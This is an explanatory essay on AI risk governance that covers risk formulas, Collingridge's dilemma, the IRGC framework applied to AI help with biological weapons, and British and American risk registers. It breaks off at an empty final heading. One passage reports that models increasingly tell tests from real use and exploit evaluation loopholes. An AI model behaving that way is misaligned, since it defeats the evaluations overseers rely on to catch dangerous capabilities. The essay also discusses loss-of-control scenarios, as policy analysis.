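# Risk governance for AI: designing institutions that can handle fast technological change over the long term

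## What risk governance is, and what AI changes

Risk governance is the set of rules, institutions and processes through which many actors identify, assess, judge, manage and communicate about risks. These actors include governments, regulators, companies, insurers, scientists and the public. Risk governance has long dealt with risks such as floods, epidemics, air pollution and nuclear power. It now also covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and in particular the risk that these systems cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on natural disasters, and some of it does not transfer well to AI.

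### The basic terms

An intergovernmental working group of the United Nations drew up a set of definitions for disaster risk. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, such as a river that floods. Exposure means that people, buildings or other assets stand where the hazard can reach them, like a housing estate on the flood plain. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make them easier to harm: the houses have one storey and many of the residents cannot drive. Disaster risk is the potential loss over a given period, and it depends on all three, together with the community's capacity to cope. PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk* condenses the idea into a formula:

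Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Because risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, it falls close to zero if any one of them does. A government that cannot stop a river from flooding can still reduce the risk by moving houses away from it. With AI, the hazard might be a system that finds and exploits software flaws faster than people repair them. The exposure is then the number of hospitals and power companies that run the software on connected machines. Their vulnerability depends on how slowly they install repairs and whether they could work by hand for a week. Some useful work on AI risk may therefore happen in organisations that don't build AI.

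The formula is also hard to apply to AI for other reasons. The UN group characterises a hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability, but nobody can give a frequency for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. AI risks can also involve an adversary, unlike natural hazards such as river floods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses threat, vulnerability and consequence instead, and discusses AI as a source of threat under the headings of capability, intent and control.

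Without data on how often an event happens, experts face deep uncertainty, meaning they cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. An insurer pricing car accidents faces ordinary uncertainty, because next year's crashes will look much like last year's. The uncertainty is deep when two researchers accept the same test results for an AI system but disagree about whether a more capable successor would escape human control. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes. Under deep uncertainty, the advice is to look for robust policies, which do tolerably well across many plausible futures, rather than the policy that is optimal for a single best guess.

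A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm so large that it overwhelms governments' capacity to respond. A severe global pandemic is the usual example. The harm from an existential risk would also be irreversible for humanity. American law defines existential risk more narrowly, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science*, includes an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems among the dangers. If people survived such a loss, it would fall outside the statutory definition of existential risk, but it could still count as a global catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by serious harm to civilisation.

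### Governance and management

The UN definitions also distinguish governance from management. Disaster risk management means applying policies to prevent new risks, reduce existing ones and deal with what remains. Disaster risk governance is the system of institutions, laws and other arrangements that guides, coordinates and oversees that work.

An AI company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them, is part of risk management. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They also reported that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

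Governance has to settle questions that a company's framework leaves open, such as whether outsiders may check the company's tests and what happens to a competitor that publishes no framework. It also has to address the combined risk from all companies. Each framework covers only one company's models, so all 12 companies could follow their own frameworks exactly and the combined risk could still exceed what the public would accept. According to the UN group, what counts as acceptable depends on social, economic, political and cultural conditions as well as technical ones. A company's engineers cannot determine it from test results, and most of the harm would fall on people who are not the company's customers or shareholders.

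### The dilemma of control

The best-known account of why new technologies are hard to govern comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology, but that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

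*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time later governments could see both, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this process entrenchment.

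He proposed that decision-makers stop relying on prediction and prefer corrigible choices, whose mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce his work to this idea and overlook his other suggestions, such as keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. For instance, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than a few very large ones with specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does not look corrigible by that standard. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

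Croy raises a serious objection. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either, so a developer could not have acted on the advice to choose the most corrigible path. The money might also be wasted if the mistakes turn out to be trivial. Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. People could foresee the consequences of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908. When people know little, they should pursue a mixture of options, including some reversible ones, but slower development may be worthwhile when they can reliably foresee a danger. For AI, the argument then depends on how much anyone can foresee, and experts disagree about that.

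History suggests that Collingridge's dilemma is real but less strict than he stated it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of experience and finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well. Some new technologies, such as cars, did harm in familiar ways. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, but they caught up, partly because they could measure and understand the pollutants. The possible accidents in nuclear power and civil aviation are complex and hard to calculate, but a limited number of competent organisations run the systems, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone disputes the need for control. The article puts the projected radiation deaths from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 at zero. For Chernobyl,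 which it treats as close to the worst case, it gives roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected later deaths from cancer.

Two qualifications in the same article make this record less reassuring. First, catching up late is a success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible, and the damage from a catastrophic risk, by definition, may not be. Second, societies have handled some kinds of risk badly: those with newly identified causes, those that depend heavily on how people and politics respond, and those that come from diffuse and loosely defined capabilities. Frontier AI seems to fit all three descriptions. It helps that few organisations can build frontier AI, as with nuclear power, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, unlike a reactor.

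More knowledge may not settle matters. The article cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is sustainable. Political pressure leads officials to resolve that uncertainty in favour of a larger catch, and the stock declines despite laws meant to protect it. A profitable AI industry could create similar pressure to interpret ambiguous test results in its favour.

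### The pacing problem and the pace of AI

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it. It overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma. The encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* quotes the writer Adam Thierer, who treats the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem with pre-emptive control as its implied solution. This is hard to reconcile with Collingridge's argument, since he thought early prediction hopeless and looked for ways to keep mature technologies changeable. His dilemma also turns on entrenchment, which can prevent control even of a technology that develops slowly, as it did with the car over decades. The pacing problem comes from relative speed, and it can cause an institution to fail even when it knows exactly what it wants to do.

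The U.S. Code supplies an illustration. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic risk, with a first report due within a year of December 2022 and another every ten years after that. A decade is a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes, which are on the statute's list of examples. Emerging technologies are on the same list. Amin, Zinaida and Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, describe what goes wrong with a slow cycle in AI: by the time anyone has formally identified a failure, developers have moved on through several generations of models. (Their picture of exponential technology against linear oversight is a concept, and they do not measure either curve in drawing it.)

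In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Because this figure tripled in a year, it will soon be out of date and is more useful as an indication of the rate of change than as a description of current systems. AI capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The same team found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

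How AI will develop is uncertain, even to experts. Bengio and colleagues, in an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, regard three courses as plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its recent rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. When they wrote, leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work, which gives some reason to doubt that AI research could already run without people. That evidence is weak, though, and may be out of date, since it dates from early 2026 and the field moves fast. *Converging Risks* likewise sets out three views of AI's trajectory and concludes that policymakers must act under uncertainty.

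Given the disagreement over whether AI progress will level off or accelerate, an institution has to work tolerably well in either case. A regulator that reviews its rules every three years might do well if progress levels off but be useless if it accelerates. A standing emergency power may be more useful in a period of fast progress, but when progress is slow it imposes burdens and invites abuse for little gain. Bengio and colleagues describe this tension as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

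### Long horizons and short warnings

People use "long-horizon" in three senses, and confusing them leads to bad designs. It can describe effects that last, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. It can describe preparations that take years, such as training inspectors or replacing the old software in a national power grid. And it can describe institutions that must persist. The American reporting duty comes round again in 2033, whoever is then in office, and somebody will have to have kept the expertise alive in the meantime. (Why elected governments find this difficult is a subject of its own.)

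These can occur separately. A permanent effect may need only a quick decision to prevent it, such as cancelling the release of one model, while a temporary disruption may take ten years of preparation. Advanced AI is hard to plan for because it may combine all three with very little warning. UN terminology distinguishes slow-onset disasters such as drought from sudden-onset ones such as earthquakes. Cities near a known fault can strengthen their buildings decades ahead because they know an earthquake is coming, even though they don't know when. With AI, the first clear sign of a dangerous capability may be a test result on a finished model or an incident after release, and the organisations that would have to respond may need years to hire staff and obtain legal powers. Plans therefore need to account explicitly for lead time, the interval between a warning sign and the response taking effect.

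AI also affects risks that already have their own institutions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists large-scale offensive cyber operations, manipulation through synthetic media, and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, alongside benefits such as better forecasting and data analysis. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. AI can cause harm directly, when a system malfunctions or escapes control, and it can also shorten the warning time for hazards that originate in another technology. For this reason, *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study from the UN's disaster risk office UNDRR, treats AI and biotechnology together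 as major drivers of accelerating change. An agency responsible only for AI models, or a biosecurity agency that ignores AI, would miss part of the risk it is meant to govern.

Designers of these institutions work in a rough order. They first have to get the risk onto an official list, estimate it without a record of past events, and decide how much of it is acceptable. They then need rules that can change with the technology and advance commitments to slow down or stop. The remaining tasks are to make the institutions last, prepare for when prevention fails, and coordinate with other countries. In practice, these tasks have to begin well before the earlier ones are finished.

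## The standard risk governance procedure, applied to frontier AI

Official risk procedures tend to follow the same order. Somebody frames the problem, experts assess it, decision-makers judge whether it is serious enough to act on, and an agency carries out the measures they choose. The fullest general version is the framework of the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation that advises policymakers and regulators. A team led by the sociologist Ortwin Renn wrote it as a white paper in 2005. Renn (2008) reprinted the paper in a book, and IRGC (2017) published a revised introduction to the framework. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the European Commission have drawn on the framework for their own risk guidance, though IRGC cannot require anyone to follow it.

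IRGC defines risk as the uncertainty and severity of the consequences that an activity or event has for something people value. This definition is looser than the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but it suits frontier AI better because it does not require an estimate of how often harm occurs.

The framework has four phases (pre-assessment, appraisal, characterisation and evaluation, and management) and a set of cross-cutting aspects. IRGC separates the people who assess a risk from the people who decide what to do about it, so that both jobs are as objective and accountable as possible. An assessor who will later have to defend the decision has a reason to look for evidence that supports it. If decision-makers produce their own evidence, nobody can tell afterwards whether they got the science wrong or made a bad decision based on sound science. The two groups still work together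 on framing, evaluation and communication.

A useful test case is an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards against this danger in 2025.

### Pre-assessment

In pre-assessment, the participants settle what the risk is, whom it concerns, how far ahead to look and which laws already apply. IRGC uses the American subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 to illustrate what can happen when this step is skipped. Critics focused on the banks and failed regulation. In IRGC's view, a pre-assessment would have treated the risk as embedded in the whole economy, with opaque financial products and political pressure to widen home ownership among its sources.

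People could frame the biological case in several ways. An AI regulator might treat the model as a product that should not go on sale without safeguards. A biosecurity agency might regard it as one more source of help, alongside textbooks and laboratory training, and care more about who can order synthetic DNA. An intelligence service would look for people who intend to use a biological weapon. A developer of freely downloadable models might see the discussion as an attempt to restrict public knowledge.

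The framing also sets the baseline. Assessors could compare a novice who uses the model with a novice who has only a search engine, or the new model with the previous one. If they compare each release only with its predecessor, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single test showing it.

The procedure gives a usable answer here. A government can bring the relevant agencies, companies and scientists together and write down the kind of user and the kind of help it is worried about, the baseline for comparison, and the period covered. It can do this without secret data or new legal powers.

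### Appraisal

Appraisal consists of a risk assessment and a concern assessment. The risk assessment covers the physical and measurable side: what could cause harm, who is exposed and how badly it could hurt them. The concern assessment is a systematic study of what different groups believe, value and fear about the risk.

IRGC's best example of the two working together is the North Sea herring fishery. It collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs that stocks were very low. When similar signs appeared in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. They had learned from earlier collapses how the fish behaved, and they had considered the concerns of fishermen, who stood to lose money in the short term.

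Assessors of the biological case have no earlier collapse to learn from, but they can still make good estimates of how vulnerable a population is to an outbreak. This depends on how quickly laboratories identify the pathogen, how many patients hospitals can treat and how long a vaccine takes. Health ministries can estimate all three from natural epidemics.

The hazard is harder to assess. To find out how much a model helps, assessors might give it to one group of novices, give another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a harmless laboratory task. They need access to the model before release, ideally to a version without safeguards. For models already in use, they also need records of attempted misuse. The developer controls both, and an outside assessor gets only what the developer chooses to share unless the law requires more.

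Frontier AI also has no agreed assessor. A developer that runs the tests, interprets the results and decides on the release is doing both risk assessment and risk management, which IRGC wants to keep separate. It can put its testers in a separate team, but they still answer to the same chief executive as the people who want to launch the product.

The obvious alternative is a government body, which in the United States would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as supporting AI adoption across the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Biological testing could fit under secure deployment, but because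 the centre also promotes adoption, it has a reason to interpret an unclear test result favourably.

The concern assessment is easier because it does not depend on the developer. Researchers can ask biologists how often a model's refusals interfere with legitimate work, or ask the public how much inconvenience it would accept to reduce risk. They have to allow for bias in the answers. People tend to rate an event as more probable if it comes to mind easily, so a survey taken just after an epidemic would probably give different results from one taken five years later.

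### Characterisation and evaluation

After the appraisal, IRGC characterises a risk by the state of knowledge about it. Each of the four types has its own strategy, with the range of participants widening from one type to the next.

| Type of risk | What makes it so | Strategy | Who takes part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Clear causes and little dispute | Routine rules, such as a law | Regulators and industry experts |
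| Complex | Causes that are hard to identify and quantify | Decisions based on the best available science, with measures that hold up even if it is incomplete | Outside scientists join |
| Uncertain | Missing or poor data | Precaution towards the source, and resilience in whatever the risk could hit | Affected groups join |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting values or readings of the evidence | Discussion that builds tolerance and tries to reconcile the sides | Civil society joins |

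Car accidents are a simple risk in this scheme, and compulsory seat belts are the routine response. A failure that spreads through an electricity grid is a complex risk. Releasing a new synthetic organism before anyone has fully assessed its effects is an uncertain risk. Genetically modified crops in Europe are the standard example of an ambiguous risk, partly because the public distrusted safety evidence from the companies seeking approval. AI developers who publish their own biological test results could face the same distrust.

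The biological case belongs to all four types. Blocking requests about a short list of known pathogens is fairly routine. The path from a model's answer to an outbreak is complex because it depends on materials, equipment, skill and luck. The size of the model's contribution is uncertain. The risk is also ambiguous because people disagree about how much open access to scientific knowledge is worth.

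IRGC expects such mixtures and advises decision-makers to choose whom to involve based on the dominant characteristic. With frontier AI, people would then disagree about which characteristic dominates. A biosecurity specialist who thinks uncertainty dominates will want precaution now, while a developer who thinks ambiguity dominates will want a public debate before any restriction. IRGC warns against discussions so inclusive that they end in paralysis and against leaving out people with a stake in an ambiguous risk, but it has no rule for choosing between these dangers when time is short.

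One option is to sort the decisions by whether they can be reversed. Under the precautionary strategy, decision-makers avoid irreversible steps, and publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is irreversible because anyone can keep a copy. A government could delay publication of the weights while the discussion continues and still allow access through the developer's servers, which the developer can withdraw. This would hinder researchers who need to run the model themselves, and the government would have to say how long the delay will last.

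Evaluation then classifies the risk as acceptable, tolerable with measures to reduce it, or intolerable. IRGC's chart for this purpose places a risk by its probability (the row) and the extent of its consequences (the column). The biological case clearly belongs in the catastrophic column, but assessors who cannot agree on its probability cannot place it in a row, so they cannot use the chart to decide whether to reduce the risk or prohibit the activity.

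### Management and the cross-cutting aspects

In the management phase, decision-makers draw up options, compare them, choose some and hand them to an agency, which monitors the results. IRGC distinguishes measures aimed at the source of a risk from measures aimed at whatever the risk could harm. In the biological case, measures at the source include training a model to refuse, giving only vetted users access to its full capabilities, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Measures of the second kind include disease surveillance, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production.

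Health ministries can act on surveillance, stockpiles and vaccines under their existing powers. The same preparations help against natural epidemics, so much of the money will be well spent even if the AI risk turns out to be small. This is probably the most useful result of the exercise.

Measures at the source are limited by a lack of authority. One common failure at this stage, according to IRGC, is that no entity is legally responsible and the risk may "fall between the cracks". In the few jurisdictions with laws on AI risk management, a regulator may be able to hold back a model's release, but it cannot recall downloaded weights and has little power over a developer abroad. Another government may also judge the same risk tolerable, as happens with nuclear power. Monitoring is difficult too, because the signs of attempted misuse are in the developer's records.

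IRGC's own biotechnology example, gene drives, raises similar questions at an earlier stage. A gene drive makes a chosen gene spread through a wild population, for instance to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. IRGC takes gene drives through every phase of the procedure and recommends that governments agree on flexible rules before anyone releases the organisms. That advice depends on there still being time before release, but AI developers have already released models without being able to rule out that those models would help a would-be attacker.

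The cross-cutting aspects are communicating, involving stakeholders and paying attention to the social context. The 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, shows how communication can fail. Six days before it, seven members of a national risk commission met to discuss a series of small tremors. According to IRGC, the scientists told the authorities that the evidence was uncertain, but the authorities told residents that the scientists did not expect a major earthquake. Courts convicted the commission members of manslaughter, and a 2015 ruling overturned the convictions.

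An official who has to announce that tests "could not rule out" that a model would help with a biological weapon faces a similar difficulty. Some people will conclude that the model is safe and others that it is a weapon. Publishing the details would let outsiders check the claim, but it could also help an attacker choose which requests to try. IRGC lists a poor balance between transparency and confidentiality among common governance failures, but it offers no general formula for balancing the two. A reasonable arrangement would be to publish the method and the overall result and let cleared reviewers see the rest, which again requires somebody with the authority to appoint the reviewers.

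Involving stakeholders can work well, though it takes time. IRGC cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success, and credits the participation of industrial, scientific and political groups. Scientists established the cause of the damage in 1985, and governments signed the treaty two years later. That was fast for a treaty, but AI can change a lot in two years.

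### What the guidelines for emerging risks add

IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) covers new risks and familiar risks that appear in unfamiliar conditions. AI help with a biological weapon is arguably both, since biological weapons are an old danger and the source of help is new. In the same document, IRGC describes its main framework as an approach to familiar risks, though also suitable for complex, uncertain and ambiguous ones. By IRGC's own account, then, frontier AI needs more than the standard procedure.

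The guidelines have five steps. An organisation looks for early signs of change, develops scenarios, chooses a strategy for each scenario, carries it out, and reviews the result. The scenarios replace a single forecast, and IRGC explains why with a small calculation. Suppose a future depends on five junctions, and at each of them the most likely outcome has a probability of 0.8. The probability that all five turn out as expected is

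0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so the most probable path has about a 67 per cent chance of not happening. The same arithmetic makes estimates for the biological case fragile. If one expert gives an attacker a 0.5 chance at each of five stages and another gives 0.9, their results are about 3 per cent and 59 per cent, nearly twenty times apart.

IRGC offers six options for the strategy: act on the factors that make the risk grow, take precautions, reduce vulnerability, change how much risk the organisation is willing to bear, use conventional tools if the risk is familiar enough, or do nothing and keep watching. Two of the examples suggest ways to address the obstacles in the biological case. REACH, the European Union's law on chemicals, requires companies to demonstrate that their substances are safe and share what they know about them, which reduces the advantage they get from holding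 the evidence. In 2014, the European Medicines Agency began a pilot that approves a new drug for limited use and widens the approval as evidence comes in. An AI regulator could copy both by requiring developers to show that their models are safe and to release them in stages. Staged release would work less well for models with open weights, because once the weights are published there is no later stage at which to stop.

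The guidelines also put more emphasis on timing. IRGC observes that opportunities to intervene in a changing system are often brief, so an organisation has to prepare its interventions in advance. IRGC also introduces a "conductor", a person who brings experts and decision-makers together, checks the methods and makes sure that somebody decides. In a government, this could be a chief scientific adviser, for example. But IRGC wrote the guidelines for single organisations. While a conductor can get ministries to agree on a plan, they have no power to make a company open its test records.

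### Other frameworks and their revisions

Four other frameworks often come up in discussions of AI risk. ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, which ISO (2026) describes as guidance that any organisation can adapt to any type of risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is specific to AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on the governance of critical risks in 2014 and also has a maturity model for judging national arrangements. The Sendai Framework is the United Nations' agreement on reducing disaster risk, which governments adopted in 2015.

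| Framework | Who uses it | Period | On rapid change | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 31000 | Any organisation | The organisation's whole life | Calls for a response to changing conditions but sets no deadlines | No |
| NIST AI framework | Organisations that build or use AI | The life of an AI system | A "living document" under regular review | No |
| OECD recommendation | National governments | No end date | Calls for looking ahead and updating national risk assessments | No |
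| Sendai Framework | UN member states | 2015 to 2030 | Covers technological and biological hazards, with no special rule for fast-moving ones | No |

None of them is binding, so none supplies the missing authority. A legislature or a contract can make any of them compulsory for some parties, but that takes a separate decision.

ISO's standard is slow to revise. On 30 November 2023, ISO registered a proposal to revise the 2018 edition (ISO 2023). The new text was at the end of the committee-draft stage on 1 March 2026 (ISO 2026), and that August, two years and nine months after the proposal was registered, ISO's *Strategic Business Plan (SBP)* (2026) still listed the 2018 edition. That may be a sensible pace for a standard that thousands of organisations have built into their procedures, because stability is part of its value, but it makes the standard a poor place for anything that depends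 on what the latest models can do. The standard also deals with risks that organisations face, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the organisation responsible. ISO has a separate group on societal risk management.

The NIST framework is also under revision. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A document that is easy to revise can thus change with the government as well as with the evidence. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile to guide critical infrastructure operators who use AI. The profile could make power companies and hospitals less vulnerable, but it is not aimed at the developers of frontier models.

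### Whether the procedure or its users are at fault

A defender of these frameworks can reply that they are sound but governments fail to apply them. IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) provides much of the material for this defence. It lists 23 common failures, ten in assessing risks and thirteen in managing them, and its main example is the British epidemic of mad cow disease (BSE).

BSE was new in 1986, and expert groups concluded that it was unlikely to harm humans but could not rule this out. Officials repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe, even as evidence grew that the disease could pass to cats and pigs. Concern for the industry delayed a ban on feeding animal remains to cattle by five weeks, and officials were very lax in enforcing a second ban, on certain offal in human food. The Department of Health was responsible for public health, while the agriculture ministry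 was responsible for animal health and the interests of farming. The two communicated slowly or not at all. By 2001 the episode had cost the government an estimated £4.4 billion, and by September 2009 the human form of the disease had killed 165 people.

Little of this was the fault of the standard procedure, since the experts had reported their uncertainty and the officials left it out. The North Sea herring case also suggests this, because regulators ignored the warnings the first time and acted on them the second. Several of the 23 failures also fit frontier AI closely, including missing a fast change in a system, letting short-term incentives outweigh distant consequences, and lacking the staff and skills to manage the risk. Governments could correct much of this with money and discipline.

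The list is a weaker defence than it looks, however, because it includes both under-reacting and over-reacting to early warnings, and both too much and too little reliance on formal models. After a disaster, an investigator can always find that the procedure was misapplied in one direction or the other. But a regulator who has an ambiguous biological test result before any disaster learns from the list only that it might be making either mistake. IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* web page gives a little more direction, warning that poor governance can lead to neglect of less prominent risks, especially those with "fat tails", where very large losses are more likely than a normal bell curve would suggest.

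During the BSE crisis, the British government could inspect herds and slaughterhouses and ban a feed, but its officials used those powers badly. By contrast, an AI regulator without a right to see test results could follow every step of the IRGC framework and still lack the evidence to complete the appraisal.

A more radical criticism is that the procedure rests on the wrong idea of cause and effect. IRGC itself accepts part of this criticism. Its *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) states that traditional probabilistic assessment does not work for complex adaptive systems, whose many parts react to one another and to their surroundings. Such a system can absorb pressure for years with little visible effect and then change abruptly. In one example from the *Guidelines*, farmers in Southeast Asia cleared mangrove forests for shrimp farms, and the coasts without mangroves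 suffered more when the 2004 tsunami arrived. An assessment that looked only at the farms' operations would have missed this risk.

IRGC's alternative has seven steps, starting with a map of the system and scenarios and ending with monitoring and review. The same guidelines acknowledge that everybody is responsible for some part of such a system while "no one has the legitimacy to act on the entire system", and a better map does not give anyone that legitimacy.

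Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies the complexity argument to AI regulation. Regulators who sort systems into risk categories assume they can list the harms in advance, that causes stay stable, and that the rules will not change how the people they regulate behave. Paz argues that in practice companies split up or relabel products to stay below a threshold, and the harm moves to where fewer people are looking. In the biological case, strict safeguards on commercial models could lead an attacker to use an open model with none. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, gives another reason to distrust fixed categories. Developers now improve models considerably after the main training run, so a rule based only on the scale of training will miss some of the progress.

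Paz's warning is useful but overstated. He offers no measured case in which displacement cancelled the benefit of an AI rule, and a safeguard that forces an attacker to use a weaker model still reduces the risk. He criticizes regulation by category, whereas the IRGC framework already provides for side effects, monitoring and revision. Ordinary methods can also address some of the biological problem, since protective equipment works the same way whether an attacker used a commercial model, an open one or a textbook. The simulations he recommends would need assumptions about how companies and attackers behave, and the evidence for those assumptions is at least as weak as the evidence for conventional estimates.

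Xavier proposes a more practical response, in which public institutions track what AI can do, decide in advance which findings trigger stricter controls, and review their arrangements every three or six months. He says he has not tested this approach. It is mainly for institutions that use AI themselves, so they could adopt much of it without waiting for new powers over developers. The frequent reviews would at least suit the speed of the technology better than ISO revisions do.

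The procedure's defenders are right about much of the biological case. Framing the risk, studying public concerns and preparing the health system all work as IRGC describes, and the complexity of AI does not excuse a government that has not done them. The critics are right that the procedure depends on conditions it cannot create, though the missing conditions are mostly legal. Assessors need a right to see the developers' evidence, and somebody needs the power to act on the assessment. A government therefore has to pass a law giving assessors access before it has the assessment that would normally justify such a law.

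## Identifying the risk: national registers and early warning

Such a law is easier to justify if AI is already on the government's national risk register, a list of dangers that many governments use to decide which emergencies to plan and train for. Ministers and newspapers may still give a danger plenty of attention if it isn't on the register, but nobody has the routine job of preparing for it.

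### How officials make a register

The British register is a convenient example because the government publishes much of its method. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment, written for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations.

Officials begin by asking experts inside and outside government which risks to include. Under the system set out in the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk's owner is the department that deals with the subject day to day, and it has to assess the risk and make sure response and recovery plans exist. The owner works from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), an unknown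 pathogen makes half the population ill.

The owner next estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A chance below 0.2 per cent scores 1, 0.2 to 1 per cent scores 2, 1 to 5 per cent scores 3, 5 to 25 per cent scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. For a malicious act, the UK Government combines the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into a single percentage.

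Impact is also scored from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services, and depends mainly on the most severe consequences. Independently chaired expert panels review the results. The unknown-pathogen pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which makes it one of the most serious risks in the register.

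The government lists a representative set of emergencies, not every possible one, and prepares for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. This makes gaps in the list less harmful than they look, since a hospital needs the same backup systems whatever has shut down its computers. But shared preparations only help once something has gone wrong. They don't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and prevention matters most for a catastrophe that would overwhelm hospitals.

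### Where AI appears

The latest British register came out in July 2026 and contains 95 risks. Defence Online (2026) reports that seven are new. The additions cover interference in democracy, cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a general failure of digital systems, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. None of them is about AI itself, which appears mainly as something that makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

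The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Its national risk register covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, with 26 entries, in July 2025. The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI. It covers biased outputs, job losses, disinformation, cyber attacks and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons, but not loss of control.

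The entry has no likelihood or impact score, because the government, like IRGC, considers traditional probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic risks. It also names no responsible department. It lists the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as an example of a mitigation, but the document says the mitigations it lists "may not represent current government policy".

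In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the government already treats AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. So DSIT has identified the danger, but it is not on the list that emergency planners use.

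Whenever the government updates the register, the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. The department responsible for the risk of biological attacks should therefore reconsider its score as AI models improve. This is sensible for dangers that AI makes worse, but it cannot work for loss of control, because the register has no acute entry for it and so no owner has to consider it.

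American intelligence agencies, by contrast, identify AI as central to national security and China as the main competitor in their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, as summarised in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). An official who sees AI mainly as a contest may well regard falling behind as the danger and safety measures as adding to it. The American law on global catastrophic risk is broader in scope, but its reports come ten years apart.

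### Which hazards can become global catastrophes

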